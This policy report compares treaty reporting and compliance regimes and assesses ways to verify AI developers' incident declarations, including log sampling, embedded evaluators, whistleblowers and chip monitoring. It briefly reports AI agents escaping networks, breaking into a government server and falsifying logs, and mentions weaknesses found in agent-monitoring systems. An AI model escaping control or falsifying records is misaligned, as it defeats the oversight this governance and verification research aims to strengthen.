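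The Chinese balloon might have been a case for notification, because China said it was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course. But China said so publicly only after the Pentagon had revealed that the balloon was over the United States. Notification has worked better for planned events. In September 2024, China gave the United States some notice before it test-fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. China had no failure to admit, and it had its own reason to give notice, because a surprise launch could have looked like an attack.

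### How far each case carries over to AI

Disease outbreaks are the closest match for what a government risks by reporting, since a government that reports an AI incident may also face bans on its exports. They are a worse match for the evidence available to outsiders. WHO can use unofficial reports because outbreaks make people ill in front of relatives, doctors and journalists, but an AI incident may be visible only to the developer's staff. No Australian agency noticed the Medicare breach, even though it left traces on a government server. A right to use unofficial reports would help an AI body most with attacks that shut something down or with harm to chatbot users. It would help much less with near misses or the theft of a model that nobody has yet misused.

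The health deadlines would also start too late for AI incidents, because they run from when national officials assess an event. They would not have shortened OpenAI's wait of at least 29 days before it told Australia about the breach. The duty to report imported cases might suit AI incidents better, because under it a state reports what it finds on its own territory, as Australia could have done.

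No government can keep fallout from crossing its border, and chemists can use the radioactive substances in it to help work out where it came from. AI incidents seldom leave such good evidence. An AI agent can work through rented servers in several countries, so investigators would often need the developer's logs to trace it. In 2017 dozens of monitoring stations detected radioactive material and investigators had good reason to suspect a particular region, but no government admitted responsibility. An AI body with only a few server records from a victim could expect to have even less chance of getting an admission.

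An AI agreement with the convention's trigger would require states to report only incidents of significance to another state. They would not have to report an escape that a developer stopped inside its own network, even though developers elsewhere might have the same weakness.

When two military aircraft collide, both sides know about it and have their own recordings. They need a channel to explain what happened and prevent escalation. Only one side may know about an AI incident, in which case the other has no reason to call. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, nevertheless model an AI channel on the maritime agreement. If the United States and China follow that model, a dispute over Taiwan could leave the channel closed when an AI agent escapes. Keeping AI separate from military affairs might not prevent this. In August 2022, China also suspended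 climate talks with the United States, though they had nothing to do with Taiwan.

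## How fully states file the declarations they owe

A secretariat can count the declarations that states fail to file, but not the outbreaks or nuclear accidents they hide. An AI body that asked states to list their most capable models each year would be asking for declarations. Several older declaration systems have published their filing records.

The table compares five of them. "On time" means by the agreement's deadline, and the next column adds the states that filed late. The Paris row leaves out the least developed countries and small island states, which may file when they like. The human-rights row counts reports rather than states, because one state may owe several.

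| Declaration | On time | Filed by a later count | Evidence on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, data for 2024 | 170 of 198 (86%) | 194 of 198 (98%) after one more month | Air measurements show large unreported emissions of one gas |
| Paris Agreement, first transparency report, due December 2024 | 72 of 120 (60%) | 105 of 119 (88%) by July 2026 | Experts review the reports, but the compliance committee has no agreed test for serious errors |
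| UN human-rights treaties, reports due in 2010 and 2011 | 16% | About a third within a year | Committees also hear from independent groups |
| World Trade Organization, subsidies, due June 2025 | At most 40% | 66 of 166 (40%) by April 2026 | Other members have listed subsidies that a state left out |
| Biological Weapons Convention, yearly declarations, early 2020s | At most about half | About half | The Soviet Union filed while hiding a weapons programme |

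### Late and missing declarations

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, has the best record. Each party reports how much of each controlled substance it produced, imported and exported in the previous year. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat counted 170 parties that sent their 2024 data by the 30 September 2025 deadline. By 31 October only Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland and Sao Tome and Principe had still not reported, and the parties named all four in a formal decision published by the Secretariat.

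Parties that report late under this treaty usually catch up. According to the Ozone Secretariat, by mid-2025 every party had reported for every year up to 2023, except that Côte d'Ivoire had sent only provisional 2023 figures for one group of chemicals. Iceland was also among the six parties whose reports the Secretariat listed as missing a year earlier, which is odd because it has the resources to file and no obvious reason to hide anything.

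The Paris Agreement on climate change requires states to file a transparency report every two years, with an inventory of their greenhouse gas emissions and an account of progress towards their climate plans. The first was due on 31 December 2024. The UN climate secretariat's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) says that 37 of the states with a firm deadline still owed something in April 2025 and that 11 had filed late. The other 72 of these 120 states filed on time. *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement* (2025) counts 86 reports by the deadline, including 13 from states with no firm deadline. Excluding those 13 gives 73, one more than the 72 from the committee's figures.

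By 10 July 2026 the number of states with a complete filing had risen to 105 out of 119, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026). The total had fallen to 119 because the United States, which had filed, left the agreement in January. The compliance committee had written to the states that missed the deadline and offered to discuss their difficulties. Twelve states that owed a report, a new climate plan or both answered none of its letters. Committee members disagreed in March and again in July about whether to name them, and postponed the question to their September meeting. The parties to the Montreal Protocol name states in the same position every year.

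States were much slower to send their new climate plans. Only 18 of 195 met the 10 February 2025 deadline, and 149 of 194 had sent a plan by July 2026. A plan commits a government to future policy, so several ministries must agree on it, while a report mostly describes what has already happened. Some committee members asked for a more explicit deadline next time, so this one may also have been less clear. The difference suggests that, under an AI agreement, states would more readily list the models their developers have already trained than declare what those developers intend to train next.

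Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have a much worse record. They must report the subsidies they give their industries, and a member with none must file a "nil" notification, according to Valencia's analysis for GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg. In April 2026 the chair of the subsidies committee said that 100 members had yet to submit the notifications due in June 2025, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026). The WTO has 166 members, so at most 66 had filed ten months after the deadline.

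Many of these notifications never arrive. Williams (2016), in *WTO Disappointed in Members Ignoring Requests to Report Their Subsidies*, reported that 89 members had not filed their 2015 notifications by October 2016. A later count, cited in All Ag News' *Half of WTO Members Haven’t Filed Subsidy Reports*, found that 57 members still had not filed them. By then the 2019 notifications were also overdue, so about a third of the membership were at least four years late. Valencia finds that the number of members that do not notify has grown since 1995, though the WTO's membership has grown too.

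States that join UN human-rights treaties report to committees of independent experts. The convention against racial discrimination, for example, requires a report every two years. In 2012 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Navi Pillay, reported that states had submitted on time only 16 percent of the reports due in 2010 and 2011, and only about a third within a year of the deadline. She added that the system was surviving partly because states did not comply, since the committees could not have handled all the reports. Her figures are old, and the committees have since simplified their procedures, so the rates may have changed.

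The committees' workload is still a problem. In 2025 a financial crisis led six committees to cancel one of their three annual sessions, which postponed at least 35 reviews, according to IMADR's *Public Statement by Civil Society Organisations* (2025). A government that files on time and then waits years for a reply has little reason to hurry with its next report. An AI body without enough staff to read the declarations it collected could also expect governments to be slow in filing them.

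The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed instead to exchange yearly declarations, which now cover topics including high-security laboratories, vaccine production and unusual outbreaks. The declarations are politically but not legally binding. They are due by 15 April, but the BWC Implementation Support Unit tells states in *How to submit* that a late declaration is much better than none. About half of the members filed in the early 2020s, more than in earlier decades.

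Declarations do little to reassure anyone when few people can read them. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* indicates that each state decides whether the public may see its declarations. *BWC Confidence Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists this restricted access among the system's weaknesses, along with low participation, doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate, and a lack of analysis.

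### Are the declarations true?

A state can file on time every year and still mislead the others, so filing rates don't measure whether declarations are accurate. The Soviet Union began sending declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention in 1987, while it was secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia first acknowledged an offensive programme in its 1992 declaration, after defectors had described it to Western governments.

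Even the Montreal Protocol's data have a large gap. Factories that make a common refrigerant also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as a by-product. Scientists estimated worldwide HFC-23 emissions from the gas's concentration in the air and found that parties had not reported 75 to 89 percent of them, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Unreported emissions from China accounted for about 20 to 50 percent of the gap. Air measurements had earlier exposed illegal production of another gas, CFC-11.

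Finding the HFC-23 gap took evidence from outside the reporting system. The secretariat could not have found it by checking whether the forms had arrived. The gap does not prove that any government lied, because a factory may have misled its government and the sources of much of the gap are unknown.

At the WTO, a member can submit information about subsidies that another member has left out of its notifications. In 2011 the United States used this procedure to list nearly 200 Chinese programmes and about 50 Indian ones. The United States was an interested party, and the rules did not necessarily require China or India to report every programme on its list. Still, the procedure gives trading rivals a reason to read one another's notifications closely, which a small secretariat may not have time to do.

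Health officials have tried a more systematic check. Under the International Health Regulations, each state reports annual scores for its own capacity to detect and handle emergencies, including its laboratories, surveillance and trained staff. Since 2016, a state can also invite foreign experts to score it in a Joint External Evaluation.

Feng-Jen Tsai and Rebecca Katz compared the two kinds of score in *Measuring Global Health Security* (2018) for the several dozen countries that had completed an external evaluation by then. They found that governments generally rated themselves higher than the experts did. The direction of the gap is more informative than its size, because the self-assessment gave the percentage of listed requirements that a country said it met, while the experts used a scale from 1 to 5. The two scores could also come from different years, and a country might have improved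 or lost staff in between.

Another limit of the comparison is that countries volunteer for external evaluation. Those with the most inflated scores may be the least willing to invite experts, in which case the true gap is larger than the measured one. The evaluations are also not fully independent, because each starts from the country's own assessment, which the experts then discuss with its officials. An official who gives too high a score may simply be mistaken about how well a laboratory in a distant province works.

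A high external score does not guarantee good performance either. Haider and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between countries' external evaluation scores and how quickly they detected COVID-19 or how many people died of it. Differences in testing, age and how deaths are recorded make such comparisons unreliable, but the result is a reason for caution about declarations of capacity in general. A state could truthfully declare that it has an AI incident office with twenty staff and a duty telephone, but its developers might not know the number. Australia had a mailbox for security tip-offs when OpenAI wrote to it about the Medicare breach.

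### Does repeated reporting improve conduct?

Writing a report might change a government's behaviour even when the report is late or flattering. Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons tested this in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), using their own data on states' reports to the UN Committee against Torture. They found that a single report made little difference, but torture became less widespread as states took part in more rounds of reporting and review.

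Creamer and Simmons's *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020) describes four ways this could happen. Officials who regularly answer experts' questions may come to accept the treaty's standards. They may also learn what other governments do and build up the offices that collect the data. At home, campaigners, journalists and members of parliament can use the review to press for change, and the committee's comments gradually clarify what the treaty requires. Creamer and Simmons found evidence of domestic pressure in independent groups' reports to the committee, press coverage and parliamentary debates.

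Governments decide whether and when to report, which weakens the evidence that reporting reduces torture. A government that has already resolved to reduce torture will find its report easier to write, so improvement may cause reporting rather than the other way round. Creamer and Simmons adjust for other differences between states, but they cannot fully adjust for unmeasured differences in political will. Torture is also hard to count. A country that opens its prisons to visitors may appear to get worse, which would hide some of the benefit of reporting.

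The domestic route also depends on publicity. Campaigners can quote a torture report, but governments would probably want to keep a list of unreleased AI models secret. Reporting to an AI body could still affect officials, who would have to find out every year what their country's developers were doing. Schwab and colleagues found that few middle powers have binding rules on general-purpose AI, so many governments would be doing this for the first time.

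### The managerial account

Lawyers and political scientists have argued since the 1990s about why states break treaties, and so about what to do when a declaration doesn't arrive. On one side, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally tend to keep their agreements. They give three reasons: governments negotiate treaties that suit their interests, a treaty in force saves officials from reconsidering each decision, and officials believe they ought to obey the law.

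Chayes and Chayes argue that states rarely violate treaties deliberately and that most failures have one of three causes. The treaty text may be ambiguous, so that a state believes it is complying when others think it isn't. The state may lack the money, staff or control over its own companies to keep its promises. Or the change may take time, as when a ministry has to build an emissions inventory from nothing. They therefore recommend clearer rules, technical help, openness and discussion of disputes. They think punishment is mostly a waste of effort, because states seldom write serious sanctions into treaties and use them even less often.

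They also do not expect perfect compliance. A treaty can work despite some violations if the other members remain confident in it, and the acceptable number of violations depends on what is at stake. A few late reports under the ozone treaty make little difference. But if one of the two states with the most advanced AI developers left a dangerous model out of its declaration, full declarations from every other state would not make up for it.

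### The enforcement account

In reply, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is often high without punishment, but argued that this is because many treaties demand little. They defined the *depth* of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, so compliance with a shallow treaty can be excellent even when the treaty has almost no effect.

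A treaty can have a high compliance rate and still change the behavior of few states. In an invented example, a treaty requires 100 states to limit emissions to a level that 90 of them already meet, and five of the other ten cut theirs to comply. Compliance is 95 percent, but the treaty has changed the behavior of only five states. A stricter treaty requires all 100 to make cuts, and 60 do, so it changes the behavior of twelve times as many states with a compliance rate of only 60 percent.

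States are also more tempted to cheat on deeper commitments, because each gains more by cheating while the others keep their word. Suppose the others have an even chance of catching a cheater and would then impose a loss of 8. A state then expects to lose 4 by cheating, so it will keep a promise if breaking it would gain 3, but not if breaking it would gain 10. To deter the second breach with the same chance of detection, the others would need to threaten a loss of more than 20. Other states can impose the loss by withdrawing cooperation that the cheater values, so Downs, Rocke and Barsoom do not insist on a court or a police force.

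Their argument is hard to test because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. If a government changes its policy before signing, to prepare for membership, the treaty will look shallower than it was. The argument also applies less to states that want to comply but cannot, since a larger penalty won't help a country with no statisticians produce an emissions inventory.

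### Who joins in the first place

Jana von Stein argued in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that states are more likely to join treaties they expect to comply with. A difference in compliance between members and non-members may therefore reflect which states chose to join rather than the effect of joining.

Von Stein's test case was a rule of the International Monetary Fund. States that accept Article VIII of the Fund's agreement promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. In 2000 Simmons found that states which accepted the article were less likely to impose restrictions, and credited the legal commitment. Von Stein re-examined the question with a statistical model that estimates the decisions to sign and to comply together, allowing for unmeasured causes that affect both. In her model, most of the commitment's apparent effect disappeared.

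Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same journal that year with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They agreed that selection matters but objected that von Stein's model depends on strong assumptions about the unmeasured causes. They instead matched each state that signed with one that did not sign but was similar in other measured respects, and still found that the commitment reduced restrictions. However, matching cannot correct for a difference that nobody has measured, such as a finance minister's private determination to open the economy. Treaties probably both attract willing states and lead some of them to keep commitments they would otherwise break, but the size of the second effect is uncertain.

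### Which failures each account explains

The managerial account fits the late Paris reports best. The states that missed the deadline told the compliance committee about shortages of money and data, staff turnover, slow approvals and armed conflict. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) describes the committee as non-adversarial and non-punitive, and 23 of the 37 states that owed a submission in April 2025 had filed by July 2026. But a government that did not want to file would also claim to lack staff, so the stated reasons are weak evidence for the managerial account.

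Of the 75 states with no firm deadline, 14 had filed by April 2025. Another 14, or 23 percent of the remaining 61, had filed by July 2026, compared with 62 percent of the states that the committee was pursuing. The deadline and the letters may therefore have helped, but the comparison is inconclusive because the states with no firm deadline are very poor countries and small islands, which would have been slower anyway.

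The Montreal Protocol combines help with pressure. Developing countries receive money from a fund whose managers use the reported data, which gives governments a practical reason to file. The parties can also suspend a member's rights under the treaty, though they normally start with assistance. Either help or pressure could therefore explain the 98 percent filing rate. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom could add that trade and production figures are easy to submit, and that reporting is much worse for HFC-23 emissions, where honest figures might oblige a government to act against its own factories.

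Small and large WTO members probably fail to file full notifications for different reasons. A small country with few subsidies gains nothing by withholding a nil notification, so inattention or a lack of staff is the more likely cause. A large economy has the staff, but a full list of its subsidies would give its rivals material for a trade dispute. The threat of enforcement therefore explains incomplete notifications by large economies better than it explains the 100 missing ones. The two problems need different remedies, and a single filing rate would not show which problem a state has.

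Human-rights reports take months to write, and an honest one may embarrass the government that writes it. The states that fail to file declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention may have no relevant laboratories, and they face no consequences for not filing. The Soviet Union, by contrast, filed false declarations even though it understood the rule and could have obeyed it, so clearer forms or technical help would not have made them true.

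Selection explains little of the high rates under the Montreal and Paris agreements, because almost every state joined both. It could matter much more for AI. The governments of the United States and China did not sign the September Call for Control. If the governments that did sign created a body by themselves, most would have no frontier developer to declare and could file a nil report each year in a few minutes. The body might then have the highest filing rate of all but receive no information about most of the world's advanced models.

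## How the body can check evidence supplied by developers

A false declaration about AI models may come from a developer whose files the body has no power to search. The body can still examine what the developer shows it, draw conclusions from what the developer leaves out, and compare both with evidence from other sources.

### What silence reveals

Suppose every developer has tested its model for a dangerous ability and has a safety score between 0 and 1, where 1 is safest. A developer can publish its score or stay silent, but cannot forge it. If all the developers with scores below 0.5 stay silent, the body will estimate each one's score at their average, 0.25. A developer with 0.4 then looks better if it publishes. Once everyone above 0.25 has published, the estimate for the rest falls to 0.125, and more of them want to publish. This continues until every developer except the one with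 the worst score has a reason to publish.

Economists call this "unravelling". Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* set out the argument in 1981. Unravelling doesn't require a legal duty to disclose, but the audience must know that the developer has a result.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops the assumption that a silent party has information to disclose. If some developers have not tested their models, a developer with a bad result can pretend to be one of them, so the body cannot assume that every silent developer is hiding something.

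Let p be the probability that a developer has a result, and let results be spread evenly from 0 to 1. Developers with a result below some threshold t stay silent. A share 1 − p of all developers are silent because they have no result, and the body can only guess 0.5 for them. A further share p × t are silent because they are hiding a result, which averages t/2. The body's estimate for a silent developer is therefore:

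[(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

A developer whose result is exactly t does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so t must equal this estimate. Solving for t gives:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Probability that a developer has a result | It withholds results below | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
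| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

A rule that made developers test their models and keep logs would raise p, the probability that a developer has a result. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of developers withholding a result falls from 41 to 24 percent among those that have one. As a share of all developers, it barely changes, from 21 to 22 percent, because more of them have a result to withhold. But fewer developers stay silent, and those that do are more likely to be withholding a result, so the body would have fewer companies to question and better grounds for questioning them.

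Logs reveal incidents only if somebody reads them, as OpenAI's late discovery of the Medicare breach showed. If a rule had required a weekly review of agents' outside connections, the company could not plausibly have said in August that it was unaware of a break-in from June.

Developers may also stay silent because disclosure would harm them, for example when a test result reveals how a model works. In the same example, suppose that every developer has a result but loses 0.1 by publishing it. Developers with scores below 0.2 then stay silent. The body estimates that their scores average 0.1, and a developer that published a score of 0.2 would also be left with 0.1 after the loss. A confidential channel to the body would reduce this loss and make the need for secrecy a weaker excuse for silence.

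Developers may disclose everything even when disclosure is costly. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, study a sender whose audience does not know how costly disclosure is. They find that full disclosure is still possible, especially when extreme outcomes are relatively common. This might apply to AI, because a developer's silence could conceal a catastrophe, and suspicion of one might hurt the developer more than disclosure would. The paper also finds that when costs are low, uncertainty about them makes disclosure less likely. This is a reason for the body to publish clear rules on what developers may keep confidential.

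A developer that has run many tests can also choose which ones to show. In models reviewed in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a sender can reveal any part of its evidence. Unravelling, in which senders disclose everything because silence looks bad, fails in these models when nobody else knows how much evidence the sender has. The body could ask developers to register each test before running it, so that a missing result would be visible. It should also ask when each test was run. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models senders for whom proving the age of information has a cost. Those with fresh information prove its age, and those with old information keep quiet. A developer might similarly leave out the date if it last tested a model six months ago and has updated it several times since.

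In all these models, the sender wants the audience to think well of it. A developer whose customers and government ignore the body's opinion has no such reason to disclose. The sender in these models also cannot forge evidence, so the body would need another way to detect forgery.

### Sampling from a complete log

No inspector could read everything that a large developer's agents do, but the body can check a random sample of the records. If 5 percent of the records in a large log are false, each randomly chosen record has a 95 percent chance of being true, and the chance that 45 of them are all true is 0.95 to the 45th power, or about 10 percent. A sample of 45 records therefore has about a 90 percent chance of including at least one false record, whether the log has a hundred thousand entries or a hundred million.

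The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every false record they check. If they recognise only half, the body needs 91 checks for the same 90 percent chance of finding at least one. It also needs more checks when false records are rarer. If they make up 1 percent of the log, it needs about 230, even if inspectors recognise every one they check.

Random sampling is therefore good at finding widespread falsification but very bad at finding a single incident. If one entry in a million describes an agent's escape, 45 random checks have a 0.0045 percent chance of including it. To look for escapes, the body would have to sample more heavily from the riskiest records, such as those of agents that connected to outside computers.

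The body must choose the sample itself, because a developer that chose it could pick 45 true records. The log must also be complete, since a developer that leaves out its false or embarrassing entries will pass any number of checks.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest a way for the body to sample a developer's sensitive data without receiving all of it. The developer gives the body a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of each record. The body picks fingerprints at random, and the developer keeps the matching records for later analysis. A changed record no longer matches its fingerprint, so the method would also reveal later tampering, including by agents like those that falsified logs during the attack on Hugging Face. Storage would cost roughly 0.01 percent as much as running the model on the same data. But the method cannot reveal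 a record that never received a fingerprint, so the body needs other evidence that the log is complete.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have mostly tested AI models through an external interface before release. These tests show how a model responds but reveal little about what a developer's own agents do inside its network. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators much the same access as an employee has to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices.

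METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, first tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack.

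The OpenAI visit is the closest precedent for what an international body might do after a notification, and its limits are discouraging. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A body in the same position could report what it saw but could hardly certify that the company had disclosed everything.

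The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host evaluators with this kind of access. Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would state whether a removal affected their conclusions. The evaluators would report serious concerns to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government. The international body would receive only the public version unless an agreement added it to those recipients.

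The evaluators' access would still depend on the developer, which might choose a friendly evaluator or let a critical one's contract lapse. It could also depend on the developer's government, as Britain found when the US government asked American companies to withhold their models. Researchers who test models from outside face a similar but smaller problem, because a developer can suspend their accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes "safe harbours" that would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and suspensions. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract, without a new law.

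### Employees

Employees may already know what is missing from a log, while an outside evaluator may not know where to look. Hundreds of people usually work on a frontier model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many others, such as data-centre staff. The six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, along with national intelligence and three layers that use hardware.

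Under the proposed whistleblower programme, the developer would regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifying body had secured against surveillance. All visits would last the same length of time, so the developer could not tell who had reported something. At the office, employees could read the parts of the developer's declaration that concerned their own work and say whether those parts were accurate. An employee who had never heard of a violation might still notice that a declared training run did not match the one they had worked on.

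Interviews, by contrast, may expose a violation that the interviewee wants to hide, because employees who have agreed on a false story must keep it consistent when questioned separately. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge both methods highly feasible and think states could have them working in less than a year.

That estimate concerns technical feasibility and assumes strong political will. The host state would have to let its citizens talk privately with foreign officials about some of its most valuable technology, and protect them from dismissal or prosecution afterwards. A government could limit the questions to agreed topics, but the most important witnesses might be people who work on secret military projects.

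Baker and colleagues admit that it is unclear how well these layers would work. A violator could confine its plans to a small, loyal and closely watched group, which could shrink further as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Rewards for information would encourage more people to speak but also invite false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after the information is independently confirmed.

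### Victims and cloud providers

A victim's computer records do not depend on the developer's honesty. After the Medicare breach, for example, Services Australia could look for traces on its own server and compare them with OpenAI's account, but only once OpenAI had told it about the breach.

A body that collected reports from victims in several countries could sometimes learn more than any one victim could. One victim might have recorded the address of a rented server and another the technique used to break in, and the two records together might point to one agent. Scher and Thiergart suggest shared, anonymous channels for reporting AI incidents, including misuse and security breaches. Such channels would accept reports from people who do not know which developer was responsible or whether AI was involved.

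Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, know who rented how many chips and for how long. If a developer declares that it used 2,000 chips in a month but its provider charged it for 5,000, the body has reason to question the declaration. But billing records contain little information about what the chips were doing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes audits of cloud providers' capacity as new to export control and relatively invasive, because they look into customers' affairs. Billing records are also less independent when the provider develops AI itself, as Google and Microsoft do.

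### Chips and data centres

The body could search for undeclared models by looking for the computers needed to train them. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so states could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites.

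Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to their owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large and visible ones, accounted for 15 percent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of the other owners but would still leave about a million chips unexplained.

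Satellites can find large sites because the cooling equipment is conspicuous. A site's size is easiest to express in H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power.

| Size of site, in H100s | Electricity use | What an observer outside could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers or water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled equipment like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
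| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

In one test, a computer program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their estimate of the detection limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The estimate also assumes that nobody has tried to hide the site. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

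The methods also require different amounts of cooperation from the state. Other countries can take satellite pictures without the state's permission, but aircraft need access to its airspace, and getting electricity records requires help from its power companies. Even complete electricity records would be ambiguous, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw a high, steady load all day.

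Inspectors could count chips and install cameras inside a declared data centre with existing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable". Inspection takes a lot of labour, however, and cannot show what happens between visits. The paper also reports that the most demanding level of AI audit, with short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

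### Checking what the chips did

A body that has counted the chips still doesn't know what they were used for. Like the IAEA, Baker and colleagues divide the problem into whether declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Declarations are correct if the declared work took place as described, and complete if there was no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

The table sets out their six layers. The column on readiness also draws on Scher and Thiergart.

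| Layer | What it could show | Readiness | What the host state must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Which model, data and code a chip ran | Early versions exist, but well-funded states could probably defeat them | Approved software on its chips, checks for tampering, and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps, which record data passing between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | In development; the strongest versions need redesigned equipment | Devices in its data centres, and access to unencrypted traffic |
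| Sensors, combined with re-running samples of the work | Whether power use and repeated calculations match the declaration | Unsolved technical problems | Sensors in its data centres, and secure computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that a willing employee knows about | Usable within a year | Regular private contact with staff |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions in employees' accounts | Usable within a year | Access to staff, with guarantees of their safety |
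| National intelligence | Hidden sites, secret plans and false declarations | In use by states now | Nothing |

In re-running, one of the hardware methods, the body picks a random part of a declared training run, repeats it on secure computers, and compares the results. In principle, the computers would report only whether the results matched, which would protect the developer's secrets. The body could also test an incident log by giving the model the recorded inputs again and checking whether it produced the recorded outputs. Deliberate randomness and small rounding errors can make a model respond differently to the same input, but Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles and find a fairly simple remedy for each.

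Sensors help the body check whether a developer has declared all its computing work. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the declared work accounts for 6.5 million and the power readings suggest that the chips were never idle, about 10 percent of the computing is unexplained.

This would rarely reveal an escaped agent. An agent running on eight chips for two days would use 384 chip-hours, about 0.005 percent of the total and far too little for the sensors to detect. Baker and colleagues limit most of their proposal to work that uses thousands of chips for months. The hardware layers are therefore better suited to verifying commitments about training and releasing large models than to finding unreported incidents.

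Built-in chip security would give the most detailed evidence, but the chips' makers did not design it to resist governments. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices avoid that expense and can use simpler, safer designs, but they too are at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, describes how to record all the traffic that enters and leaves a group of AI chips. The recordings would provide raw evidence of what the chips did, but others would have to work out whether that activity complied with the rules.

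Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. If inspectors cannot rely on chips to report their own location, they can go and count them. This makes an early agreement technically possible, but host states would have to grant the most access at the beginning, when they trust one another least.

Several layers of checks are better than one if they fail independently. If each of three independent layers missed half of all false declarations, all three together would miss only 12.5 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). They would miss more if one government agency had found a way around all of them. Extra layers also help little if they all check the same thing. If the body would catch 90 percent of false declarations about known data centres but only 20 percent of hidden data centres, a state that wanted to cheat would build a hidden one.

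Some evidence, such as an unexplained rise in power use, will be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest the body should then ask for clarification, investigate the site more closely and, if doubt remains, request more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. Under their plan, this last step needs the state's cooperation.

### National intelligence

Intelligence gathering is the only one of the six layers that works without permission from the suspected state. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. They would leave spying to states, because an international agency with its own spies would create new risks for every member. In an agreement between the United States and China, other countries might rely on the two to watch each other.

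The body would still have to check any intelligence it received, as the IAEA did with the forged documents about uranium from Niger. It can best use intelligence to decide what evidence to collect itself, for instance by requesting a particular log or a visit to a particular building.

### What the IAEA gained after Iraq

The IAEA made this change in the 1990s. Iraq had accepted the agency's inspections in 1972, and inspectors checked that the nuclear material it declared was still there. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment and a bomb, partly at Tuwaitha, a research centre the inspectors regularly visited. They had no routine right to enter the other buildings there. Their checks showed that Iraq's declarations were broadly correct, but not that they were complete.

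After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council imposed much more intrusive inspections on Iraq as a condition of the ceasefire. Inspectors found the enrichment programme within months, with help from American intelligence and a defector's account. They had powers that no state had ever accepted voluntarily, so their success did not show how the agency would manage elsewhere.

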